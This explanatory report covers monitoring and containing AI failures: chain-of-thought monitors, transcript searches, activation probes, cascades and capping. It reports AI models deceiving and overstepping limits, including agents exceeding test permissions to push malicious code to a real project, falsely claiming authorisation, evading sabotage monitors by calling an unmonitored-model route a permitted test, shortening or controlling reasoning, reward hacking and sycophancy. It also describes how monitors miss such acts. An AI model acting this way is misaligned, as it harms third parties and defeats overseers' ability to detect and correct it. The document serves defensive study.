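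For its review of past transcripts, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding these particular behaviours. If the system it now runs includes those improvements, a day's warning is probably optimistic for a failure nobody has seen before. Anthropic's newest live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but the same caution applies because Anthropic built them in response to those incidents. Its offline monitor is a fairer test, since Anthropic intended it primarily for catastrophic sabotage, and it failed on the most worrying of the three transcripts.

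### Coverage and false alarms

The more basic problem was that the monitors were not running. OpenAI already monitored many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If a company reviews one transcript in ten, even a perfect monitor has a 90% chance of missing a single bad run. In its review of the cybersecurity parts of Anthropic's August risk report, the blog ai.rud.is (2026) called the sampling rates the main finding on monitoring.

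Both companies have since expanded their monitoring. Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also monitors public use of the newer GPT-6 Astra when the model uses tools.

Monitoring every transcript produces many flags. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because detecting a problem in one transcript is different from raising an alarm across millions. The distinction is sound, but "little practical protection" seems too strong. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor raised 34 serious flags against GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags, and a large company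 could hire enough people to review them. The system still has to rank the flags correctly, because reviewers may not reach a real problem in a low-priority queue until the harm is done.

### Searching old transcripts

Stored transcripts let an operator look for failures that live monitoring missed. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access during a hacking test, and found three incidents. To disclose the incidents quickly, it had relied on an agentic search, in which a model chooses which records to examine. This search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed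 since January.

The next search relied much less on assumptions about where incidents would be. It covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. This left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

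This is reassuring, though four known cases are a small test. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, if each detection were independent. The first stage also looked only for signs of internet access, so it could have missed a model that sabotaged its work on an isolated machine. The design was well suited to finding out how far this particular failure had spread, which was Anthropic's question and the one Baxter got wrong in its first recall of heparin.

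Old transcripts can reveal trends as well as incidents. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, it found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent during the run, which would have been a warning to anyone tracking the rate at the time.

### Less informative reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on models continuing to write down the reasoning that matters. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a substantial drop in monitorability, measured with tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI researchers. In each test, a model performs a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did, such as whether a planted hint influenced its answer. The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied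 by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors given only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most reasoning lengths. Most of the drop came from Astra writing less reasoning, sometimes none. In several tests the gap largely closed when Astra's reasoning was as long as Sol's, but some of the drop remained. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. On coding tasks that could not be done honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described its own as a way around the rules. OpenAI considers this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, the same weakness that misled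 Anthropic's monitor.

Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules as they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about a thousand tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the trivia question it had been given, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. When OpenAI introduced this kind of test, it still found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. The trend may extend beyond OpenAI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model among those best able to control their reasoning, which is weak evidence that it is harder to monitor.

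OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol. Those instructions are a fair caveat to the findings on deliberate evasion, but they do little to explain Astra's shorter reasoning, which appeared in tests where nobody asked it to hide anything.

### What still works

Monitoring works better when it includes the model's actions. On the same tests, action-only monitoring worked better on Astra than on Sol, but the reasons were not always reassuring. In one task, both models smuggled out confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them in conspicuous blocks of encoded text, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

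OpenAI also told Astra to sabotage a replica of its internal services while doing real coding work. Astra often evaded monitors that received only its reasoning, but almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that received the whole transcript, including its actions. OpenAI's production system was less reliable and sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority level, which pages the security team. In one run, Astra sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and described the change as a permitted test. A specialised monitor with the full transcript accepted that description.

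OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside text about something else, so when a task is hard enough to require a lot of written reasoning, the model's plan should still be visible. But Astra can do much more without writing down its reasoning than earlier models could. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggested that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

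Follow-up questions can recover some of what a short chain of thought leaves out. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that asking them and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the answers makes a model easier to monitor. The technique worked well on Claude Opus 4.7. The model usually claimed at first that it had permission to attack the real company, but when Anthropic asked who had granted that permission, it conceded every time that it had none. The technique worked much less well on Mythos 5, which admitted bias only about 23% of the time when asked about its own transcript.

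Failures that look like honest mistakes are the hardest to detect from outputs, logs and written reasoning. If a model deliberately does poor safety research and doesn't write down why, its actions may be indistinguishable from those of a less capable model. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activations as one alternative.

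## Detecting failures from internal activations

When a failure leaves little trace in what a model writes, an operator can look for it in the model's activations, usually with a probe. Google DeepMind has put probes into the public versions of Gemini, and Anthropic has tried them on live traffic to Claude, in both cases mainly to catch people misusing the model. There is much less evidence about probes for failures that start with the model itself.

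### Building a probe

A developer first collects labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training examples included attack requests labelled by security experts, ordinary chat and coding requests, and harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Without the harmless security questions, a probe could do well in training by reacting to any mention of hacking.

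The developer then runs the model on each example and records the model's activation h for every token. The Gemini probes use one layer from the middle of the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's probe for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This probe uses every layer because versions that used fewer missed more attacks.

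The simplest probe is one line of arithmetic:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a single number added to the weighted sum. The sigmoid maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as an estimated probability that the example is bad. Training leaves the monitored model unchanged and adjusts only w and b to reduce a penalty, which is −log p for each bad example and −log(1 − p) for each good one.

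The toy flattery score, with direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a cut-off of 1.5, takes this form if we set w = 4d and b = −6, which makes p = 0.5 at the cut-off. The activation that scored 2.0 then gets p = 0.88, and the one that scored −0.2 gets p = 0.001. The grateful reply, (3.2, 0, 2.4), still sets off a false alarm, with p = 0.84. If the developer adds grateful replies to the harmless examples, training can move weight onto the activation's second number, which averages 1.3 in the flattering replies and is zero in the grateful one.

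This gives a score for every token, but the operator needs one decision for the whole text. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a harmful request of 10 tokens that score 5 each, while all the other tokens score −1. The average is −0.94, barely different from the −1 of a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score finds the request, but a single stray token can also set off the alarm. A common compromise is to average the scores over a short window, slide the window along the text and keep the highest average. With a 10-token window, the highest average is 5 for the harmful request, compared with −0.4 for a harmless prompt in which one stray token scores 5.

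Anthropic's probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, which makes the probe harder to train. Each training label covers a whole exchange, and two exchanges may begin identically before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the scores for the harmless shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the opening counts for very little.

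Next, the developer sets a threshold using held-out traffic (examples not used in training). Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error, giving a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. These weights reflect how rare attacks are, and a company with different priorities would get a different threshold from the same probe.

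Setting a strict threshold requires many harmless sessions. If the operator sets it at the highest score among m such sessions, the chance that the actual false-alarm rate is above a target α is (1 − α)^m. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that keeping this chance below 5% requires at least 59 sessions when α is 5%. By the same formula, it requires about 3,000 when α is 0.1%. The sessions must be independent of one another, so 3,000 turns from a few long sessions are not enough.

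Finally, the operator passes whatever the probe flags to a slower check that uses more compute, usually a language model that reads the text. Engineers call this a cascade.

### Why probes are cheap to run

The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra work is the probe's arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A linear probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that its probes used about a million times less compute than medium-sized text monitors that performed comparably.

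Building a probe takes more work than running it. Someone has to collect the examples, and a probe trained on one model's activations usually will not work on another model. Training also takes more compute on long texts, and the compute needed rose 22-fold when Kramár and colleagues trained a probe directly on very long prompts.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Serious failures are rare, so a monitor has to check nearly every session, and it matters that each check takes little compute. Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are bad. The probe catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. A second check runs only on the sessions the probe flagged. Of those, it catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

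| | Bad sessions | Good sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Flagged by both checks | 81 | About 100 |

With the probe alone, fewer than one flag in a hundred is real, even though its false-alarm rate seems very low. After the second check, 181 flags remain, of which 81 are real, and a small team could read all 181 in a day. The second check takes more compute, but it runs on only about 0.1% of the traffic.

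This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently. That means the second check is no more likely to flag a good session that the probe has flagged than any other good session, and no more likely to catch a bad session that the probe has caught than any other bad one. But both checks might react to the same security jargon. On its own, the second check would wrongly flag about 100,000 of the day's good sessions, and those could include all 10,000 that the probe wrongly flags. The second check would then remove no false alarms, and the team would have 10,000 to read instead of 100.

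Overlap among the missed failures, by contrast, helps the cascade, because a session has to trip both checks. If each check catches 90 of 100 bad sessions, the cascade catches the most when both miss the same ones (90, against 81 if they err independently). Shared misses do hurt an operator who runs both checks on every session and acts on either alarm, who would then catch 90 bad sessions instead of the 99 that independent checks would catch.

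Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared classifiers on jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The probe's scores agreed less with those of a small text classifier than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and used less compute. The comparison included only attack attempts, so it provides evidence about shared misses but very little about shared false alarms.

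A trial on live traffic is more informative about false alarms. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran a cascade on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in shadow mode, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a text classifier, and the cascade as a whole would have refused 0.05%. So the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges that the probe had found suspicious, which it could not have done if the two shared most of their false alarms. (The final decision combined both scores with nearly equal weight, so the text classifier could not simply overrule a very confident probe.)

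The cascade with the probe used about a fortieth as much compute as running a text classifier on every exchange, and about an eighth as much as an earlier cascade of two text classifiers. The evidence that it was also more robust is weaker. Paid testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the text-only cascade. At the text-only rate, they would have found fewer than two on average, so the difference could easily be chance. The cascade with the probe also refused slightly more production traffic, 0.050% compared with 0.036%.

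A refusal rate of 0.05% is low for a system that blocks automatically, but on 10 million exchanges a day it would mean 5,000 refusals, too many for an incident team to investigate one by one.

### Probes against language models that read the text

Kramár and colleagues tested probes and Gemini language models on the same prompts. They instructed the language models to look for cyberattack requests. The windowed probe, which they selected for further experiments, uses the sliding windows described above, with learned weights for the tokens inside each window. The averaged probe takes the mean over all tokens.

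| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Windowed probe | Averaged probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 25.5% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 6.1% | 55.4% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 13.5% | 27.4% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Missed attacks that another model had disguised | 20.7% | 41.8% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

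The windowed probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, lower than Flash Lite (3.71%) but slightly higher than Flash (2.04%) and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%). It cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Flash was much better than the probe at recognising attacks that emerged over several turns or that another model had hidden in a story, perhaps because these take more interpretation.

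The researchers also combined the probe and Flash in a cascade. It used the probe's classification when the probe's score was below a low threshold or above a high one, and sent the remaining prompts to Flash. The cascade sent 8% of the prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide and most of them overlap, so the evidence for the saving in cost is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

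The worked example was optimistic compared with these results. The windowed probe's false-alarm rate on ordinary requests was 0.7%, which would produce about 70,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions. Flash alone would produce about 30,000. The Gemini probes also read only the user's prompt, so they cannot detect a model that responds to an innocent request by doing something harmful, which is the most important case in a model failure.

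One of the Gemini paper's co-authors writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a language model is usually a better classifier than a probe. Exceptions include services where a language model would be too expensive or too slow, and failures such as deception, where the operator may not be able to trust what the model writes. Adversaries can defeat probes, as they can other monitors.

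### Long texts and long sessions

The averaged probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts because its score was diluted, as in the 1,000-token example. It had been trained on short prompts, but the test prompts held whole code repositories, and the comparable harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that learned which tokens to weight most heavily still missed 88%. Training directly on long prompts cut the miss rate to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost, while the windowed probe missed 3.0% after training only on short examples. One of the probes that looked for the highest score caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

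Agents cause a related problem, because each action is a new opportunity for a false alarm. If a probe wrongly flags an innocent action with probability p, and the errors are independent, then the chance of at least one false alarm in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Gao gives the example of a 5% false-alarm rate, which becomes 40% over 10 opportunities and 64% over 20. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 took more than 1,800 actions before it discovered the outside company's system. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action, a harmless session of that length would have about an 84% chance of a false alarm. An operator who ends a session at the first flag therefore has to set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate for whole sessions, not single actions.

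Gao also shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss failures. AUROC, which researchers often report for probes, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Gao tested probes on an agent built from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The agent read a tool result containing planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, and the probe predicted whether the agent would carry them out. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.

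A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch no bad cases, because the AUROC averages over the whole ranking while the threshold depends on the few good cases with the highest scores. If those cases outscore every bad case, the probe catches nothing. Thresholds also transferred poorly to new cases. Gao set two other activation-based monitors to allow 10% false alarms, but they produced 19% and 20% on new cases. A monitor that used only the visible text did no better. It caught 2 of the 38 bad cases at the stricter setting and produced 20% false alarms at the looser one.

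The agent test was small, and Gao does not conclude that probes fail in general. In a separate test on high-stakes requests, adding activations to a simple text classifier raised its detection rate from 38% to 64% at the 5% setting.

A probe's usefulness also depends on what it is meant to predict. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.99 in some tests, but its probes detect whether an agent has read a planted instruction, not whether it will obey. Strong internal signs of exposure don't mean the agent will act safely, since the paper also found them alongside unsafe behaviour. Operators can use such a probe as a warning to watch the agent's next few actions closely.

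### Topic and intent

Probes often respond to a text's topic rather than the intent behind it, which is what operators want to detect. The windowed Gemini probe wrongly flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary requests. Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than its text classifiers did. Text monitors have this weakness too, and Flash did worse than the Gemini probe on the security questions.

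Anthropic replayed its cyber classifiers on its incident transcripts, and the results show both the benefit and the drawback. Scores from probes flagged more than 40% of the models' turns, although Anthropic does not explain the probes' design or say how much activations contributed to the alarms that the exercise's instructions set off.

The probes flagged a far larger share of the Claude Mythos 5 transcript than the offline text monitor did, because the model's reasoning had misled the monitor. They also flagged far more of the internal research model's transcript than did the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code. But the probes had an easier task, because they only had to recognise offensive hacking. They flagged many turns from before the models reached the public internet, when the models were still doing the exercise as Anthropic intended.

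So the replay is good evidence that the classifiers would stop a customer who tried to use Claude for an attack like these, but it does little to show that probes can recognise a model exceeding its instructions. To train probes to do that, an operator would need pairs of sessions on the same subject, with the model staying within its instructions in one and exceeding them in the other.

Another approach is to detect several narrower concepts and combine them. GAVEL, a system described in SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026), detects elements such as "create content" and "personal information" in a model's activations. An operator then writes rules that combine these elements to identify threats such as phishing. This could help after an incident, because writing a rule is quicker than collecting a new training set. GAVEL is still a research project, and the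 reliability of its rules is limited by the accuracy of its detectors.

### Detecting a model that cheats

Reward hacking is a failure of the model itself, in which it gets a high score on a task without doing what the people who set the task wanted, for example by finding the answer key. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a direction in the activations that accompanies this behaviour. Goodfire found the direction by subtracting averages, as in the flattery example, using simple synthetic code samples.

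Goodfire checked what the direction represented by looking for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers to run fast only during speed tests. Another was about a program that hid information in an image so that it could cheat at its task later. These texts look little like the training examples, so the direction is less likely to reflect only a quirk of the synthetic code. But because they are about cheating, they don't show whether the direction separates a model that cheats from one that considers cheating and decides against it.

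According to Goodfire, its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss. It also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks. These rates depend on a broad definition of reward hacking, which includes recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution. Many developers would consider some of these less serious than stealing an answer key.

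If cheating is nearly this common, false alarms matter much less. When 500 of 1,000 training runs involve cheating, a probe with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 450 bad runs and 25 good ones, so about 95% of its flags are correct. On the service with 10 million sessions a day, 100 of them bad, the same probe would flag about half a million good sessions daily. A probe can therefore be very useful for finding faulty training tasks even if it raises too many false alarms to monitor the deployed model.

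A probe may also detect nothing that a simpler check would miss. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment in which a very small model learned to exploit a planted bug in the program that marked its arithmetic. A probe detected the cheating with an AUROC of 0.998, but the model was copying a number from the prompt, so checking whether its answer matched that number caught every case. The probe did little better than chance before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful. A later attempt to produce better-disguised cheating failed because the model never learned it. This was one toy task, and larger models do disguise what they are doing, but the result shows why a probe needs to be compared with the simplest alternative.

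Gao argues more generally that once a model is fixed, its activations contain nothing that a perfect reader of the whole text could not work out, because the model computes them from that text. No such reader exists, so probes still have a practical advantage. The model has already done much of the interpretation, and a probe can pick up the result with almost no extra computation. This advantage should be greatest where the signs of failure are hard to find in the text, but reliable labels are also hardest to get in those cases.

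### Failures that nobody has labelled

All the probes so far require someone to have thought of the failure in advance. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the Mythos 5 incident, so had little reason to build a probe for it.

One way around this problem is to learn what normal activations look like and flag departures from them. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a monitor for silent failures, in which an agent misses its goal without producing an error message. The researchers fit the monitor and set its threshold using only successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure. The monitor measures how far each step of a new run lies from the successful runs, relative to their usual spread, and scores the run by its most unusual step. This requires no extra runs of the model.

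However, unusual behaviour is often harmless. A new tool, an unfamiliar language or a change in what customers ask for can move activations away from the reference runs. A failure that was already common when the operator collected those runs will look normal. Someone also has to confirm that the reference runs succeeded, which is hard when failures are silent.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) studies failures that emerge as a model changes. Its method summarises how activations move through a small number of states as the model works. Qu prepared a monitor on an early version of a coding model, without any examples of that model cheating. After further training made cheating more common, the unchanged monitor detected it in the later version and located where it happened. This is encouraging for developers who update their models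 often. However, Qu was looking for a known kind of failure, which is easier than detecting a completely unexpected one.

When an operator has only a few examples, two techniques can improve probes. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes worked much better when the model was first given a prompt about the property being detected, especially when training data were scarce or differed from the test data. The model has to process the extra text, so the probe saves less compute. Probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features also did better than ordinary probes that had no such prompt. Training an SAE requires no labels, but it is a large job, and people still have to work out what its features mean.

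NLAs can reveal a problem that nobody specified in advance, because they describe activations in open-ended text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. NLAs need far more computation than probes, because a full copy of the model has to write a passage of text to describe each activation, whereas a simple probe computes one dot product. An operator could run NLAs on a sample of transcripts but not on every token of 10 million sessions, and someone would have to read the descriptions and discard made-up details. Once the operator has found a real failure this way, they can collect examples of it and train an ordinary probe to detect it in all the traffic.

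## Containing a failure

Once an alarm turns out to be real, the operator has to limit the harm, usually before anyone knows the cause. Microsoft tells its incident responders to aim to reduce active harm within the first hour, extend their measures to related cases over the next 24 hours, and take longer to fix the source of the problem. The investigation starts immediately and continues during this work.

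### The available actions

An operator can do anything from switching off the whole service to altering a few numbers inside the model. The table lists these actions from widest to narrowest. The speeds are rough, and all assume some preparation.

| Action | Speed | Main side effect | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the service | Minutes to an hour | Everyone loses it, including people who depend on it | The company running the model; a customer can stop only its own use |
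| Roll back the model | About a day for a very large service | Users lose the new version's improvements | The company running the model; a customer only if the provider still offers the old version |
| Withdraw tools or network access | Minutes | Agents can't finish legitimate work | Whoever runs the tools, often the customer |
| Restrict users | Minutes | Innocent users may lose access | The provider, or a customer for its own users |
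| Change the instructions | Minutes to hours | Other behaviour may shift, and the model may not comply | The provider in its own app, customers in theirs |
| Add a filter | Minutes for a list of blocked phrases, days for a new classifier | It blocks some harmless requests | Either |
| Intervene on activations | Minutes with a tested direction, otherwise probably days | Unrelated abilities may suffer | Only someone with access to the model's internals |

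A company that rents a model through an interface can therefore do a lot to protect its customers without access to the weights or activations. Someone who downloads a model's weights can use every action in the table on their own copy, but the developer has almost no way to contain a failure in that copy (Tech Policy Press, 2024).

The article describes a toolkit from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that also includes a list of approved users and limits on how often people can use a model. These measures work much better against misuse, where a few people cause most of the harm, than against a model that misbehaves with everybody.

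Changing a model's system prompt is quick but may not protect every user. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, it found some replies about suicide and self-harm worse than those of earlier models. It dealt with this largely by updating the system prompt in its own app, and left retraining for later releases. Businesses that build products on the model write their own system prompts, so the app's update does not protect their users.

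There is little systematic evidence about which actions work best. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classified the responses in 6,893 entries from three databases of AI incidents. It used one news article per incident to record what organisations reportedly did, including lawsuits and denials as well as technical restrictions. It did not measure whether these responses reduced the harm.

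### Two containments

Two well-documented cases, one from public use and one from testing, show how much an operator can do to contain a failure without looking inside the model.

| | GPT-4o update | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Failure begins | 24 April 2025 | 25 July 2026 |
| Operator recognises it | By 27 April | Morning of 28 July |
| First containment | New system prompt, late on 27 April | All runs stopped within an hour of the alert |
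| Containment complete | Rollback finished about 29 April | Same hour, apart from material left online |
| Public account | 29 April, then in detail on 2 May | 4 August |

OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update over a Thursday and Friday. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints from users that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable.

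Before release, automated evaluations had raised no serious concern, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests used to decide on a release evaluated it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the trial results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

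The trial may have been worse than uninformative, because a test that counts approval can record flattery as an improvement.

Each of the training changes that OpenAI suspected, including the reward based on users' ratings, had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

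OpenAI changed the system prompt before it began the rollback because this was fast and removed much of the harm. The rollback took around 24 hours, since OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. It reached free users overnight, and paying users were due to get it later on 29 April, according to The Decoder (2025). The quick, partial fix was worth making even for one day because 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

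The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes an incident during one of its tests in its *Incident Report* (2026). In late July 2026, AISI was running seven models through a hacking challenge, for a total of 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were off. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project.

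Within an hour of the alert, AISI stopped all related tests, cut off its staff's access to the most capable models, ended every run and isolated the machines. Staff reviewed the full set of runs only afterwards, using automated scans and expert reading. They found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI could act so fast partly because its test agents had no customers. The hour is also measured from the alert, when the agents had already been misbehaving for three days. During that time, a human maintainer of the project prevented the worst outcome by spotting the malicious code and refusing to accept it. Nothing on AISI's side had prevented it.

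Stopping the runs did not undo everything the agents had done. One agent had left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents had found and used them. AISI therefore had to work with GitHub to remove this material and notify the people the agents had contacted. For an agent with internet access, containment includes cleaning up what it leaves on other people's systems, because another agent may use it.

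Neither OpenAI nor AISI reported using the model's activations to contain its failure. Complaints were enough for OpenAI and network traffic was enough for AISI, but such evidence may not remain sufficient. Lindsey argues that monitoring activations has become more urgent because newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, do more of their thinking without writing it down. But a live monitor that read the agents' commands could also have shortened AISI's three days, and AISI is now introducing live monitoring of its tests.

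### Blocking only the affected sessions

White-box methods are most useful for making containment narrower. A probe can stop one session without interrupting the others. The cascade that Anthropic tried on live traffic would have refused about one exchange in 2,000, whereas a shutdown would block all of them.

The operator can also choose whether to end the session, take away the agent's tools, or pass the request to another model when the probe fires. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 when a classifier detects hacking. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks but keeps nearly all its ability on other subjects. This is a rollback for a single request, and like any rollback, it fails if the older model has the same fault.

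A probe built for an earlier problem may already cover a new one. For example, Goodfire's reward-hacking probes could let a developer halt a training run if the model starts to cheat. An unfamiliar failure needs a new probe, and one incident provides few examples to train it on. Resampling the recorded transcript can produce more, but they will all resemble the original. So the operator will normally need one of the wider measures during the first hours. Later, the probe lets the operator reopen the service to everyone else before the model is fixed.

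### Steering and capping

An operator can also change the model's activations and let the session continue. Steering moves every activation by the same amount:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction with length 1, and α sets how far to move along it. With the toy flattery direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = −1, the flattering activation (2, 1, 3) becomes (1.4, 0.2, 3), and its flattery score falls from 2 to 1. However, steering also lowers the score of the activation (−1, 0.5, 3), which needed no correction, from −0.2 to −1.2.

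Capping avoids this. The operator chooses a range of acceptable scores, from a floor a to a ceiling b, and calculates the activation's score, or projection, p = h · v. The rule is then:

- if p is above b, h′ = h − (p − b)v
- if p is below a, h′ = h + (a − p)v
- otherwise, h′ = h

With a ceiling of 1.5 and no floor, (2, 1, 3) becomes (1.7, 0.6, 3), which scores 1.5, and (−1, 0.5, 3) doesn't change. The grateful reply that set off a false alarm earlier, (3.2, 0, 2.4), scores 1.92, so the cap lowers its score by 0.42. The user still gets an answer, though perhaps a slightly less warm one. A probe that blocked the session would have given them no answer, so a false alarm should usually do less damage with a cap.

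*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies ceilings and a floor to the tokens of a model's written reasoning. The ceilings limit unwanted content, while the floor pushes the model to refer to its written rules of conduct when it otherwise wouldn't. Tightening a threshold strengthens the effect but also alters more of the reasoning.

### The Assistant Axis

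In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of capping. They asked three open-weight models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. For each model, they averaged the activations in each role, then subtracted the mean of these role averages from the model's average activation when it behaved normally. The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis. A high score along it means that the model is acting in its usual role as a helpful assistant.

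In simulated conversations, models scored high on similarity to their usual assistant persona while they helped with code or editing. Their scores fell when a user was emotionally distressed or pressed them about their own consciousness. Harmful replies were more likely when scores were low, though far from certain. Angel and demon personas are about equally distant from the usual assistant, but the demon persona did more harm.

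The cap here sets a minimum score but no maximum, because the aim is to stop the model drifting too far from its usual character. Lu and colleagues set the minimum at the 25th percentile of all the scores they recorded, close to the ordinary assistant's average. Capping one layer had little effect, so at every token they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The cap reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a character who would help with harmful requests. It did not lower the models' scores on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

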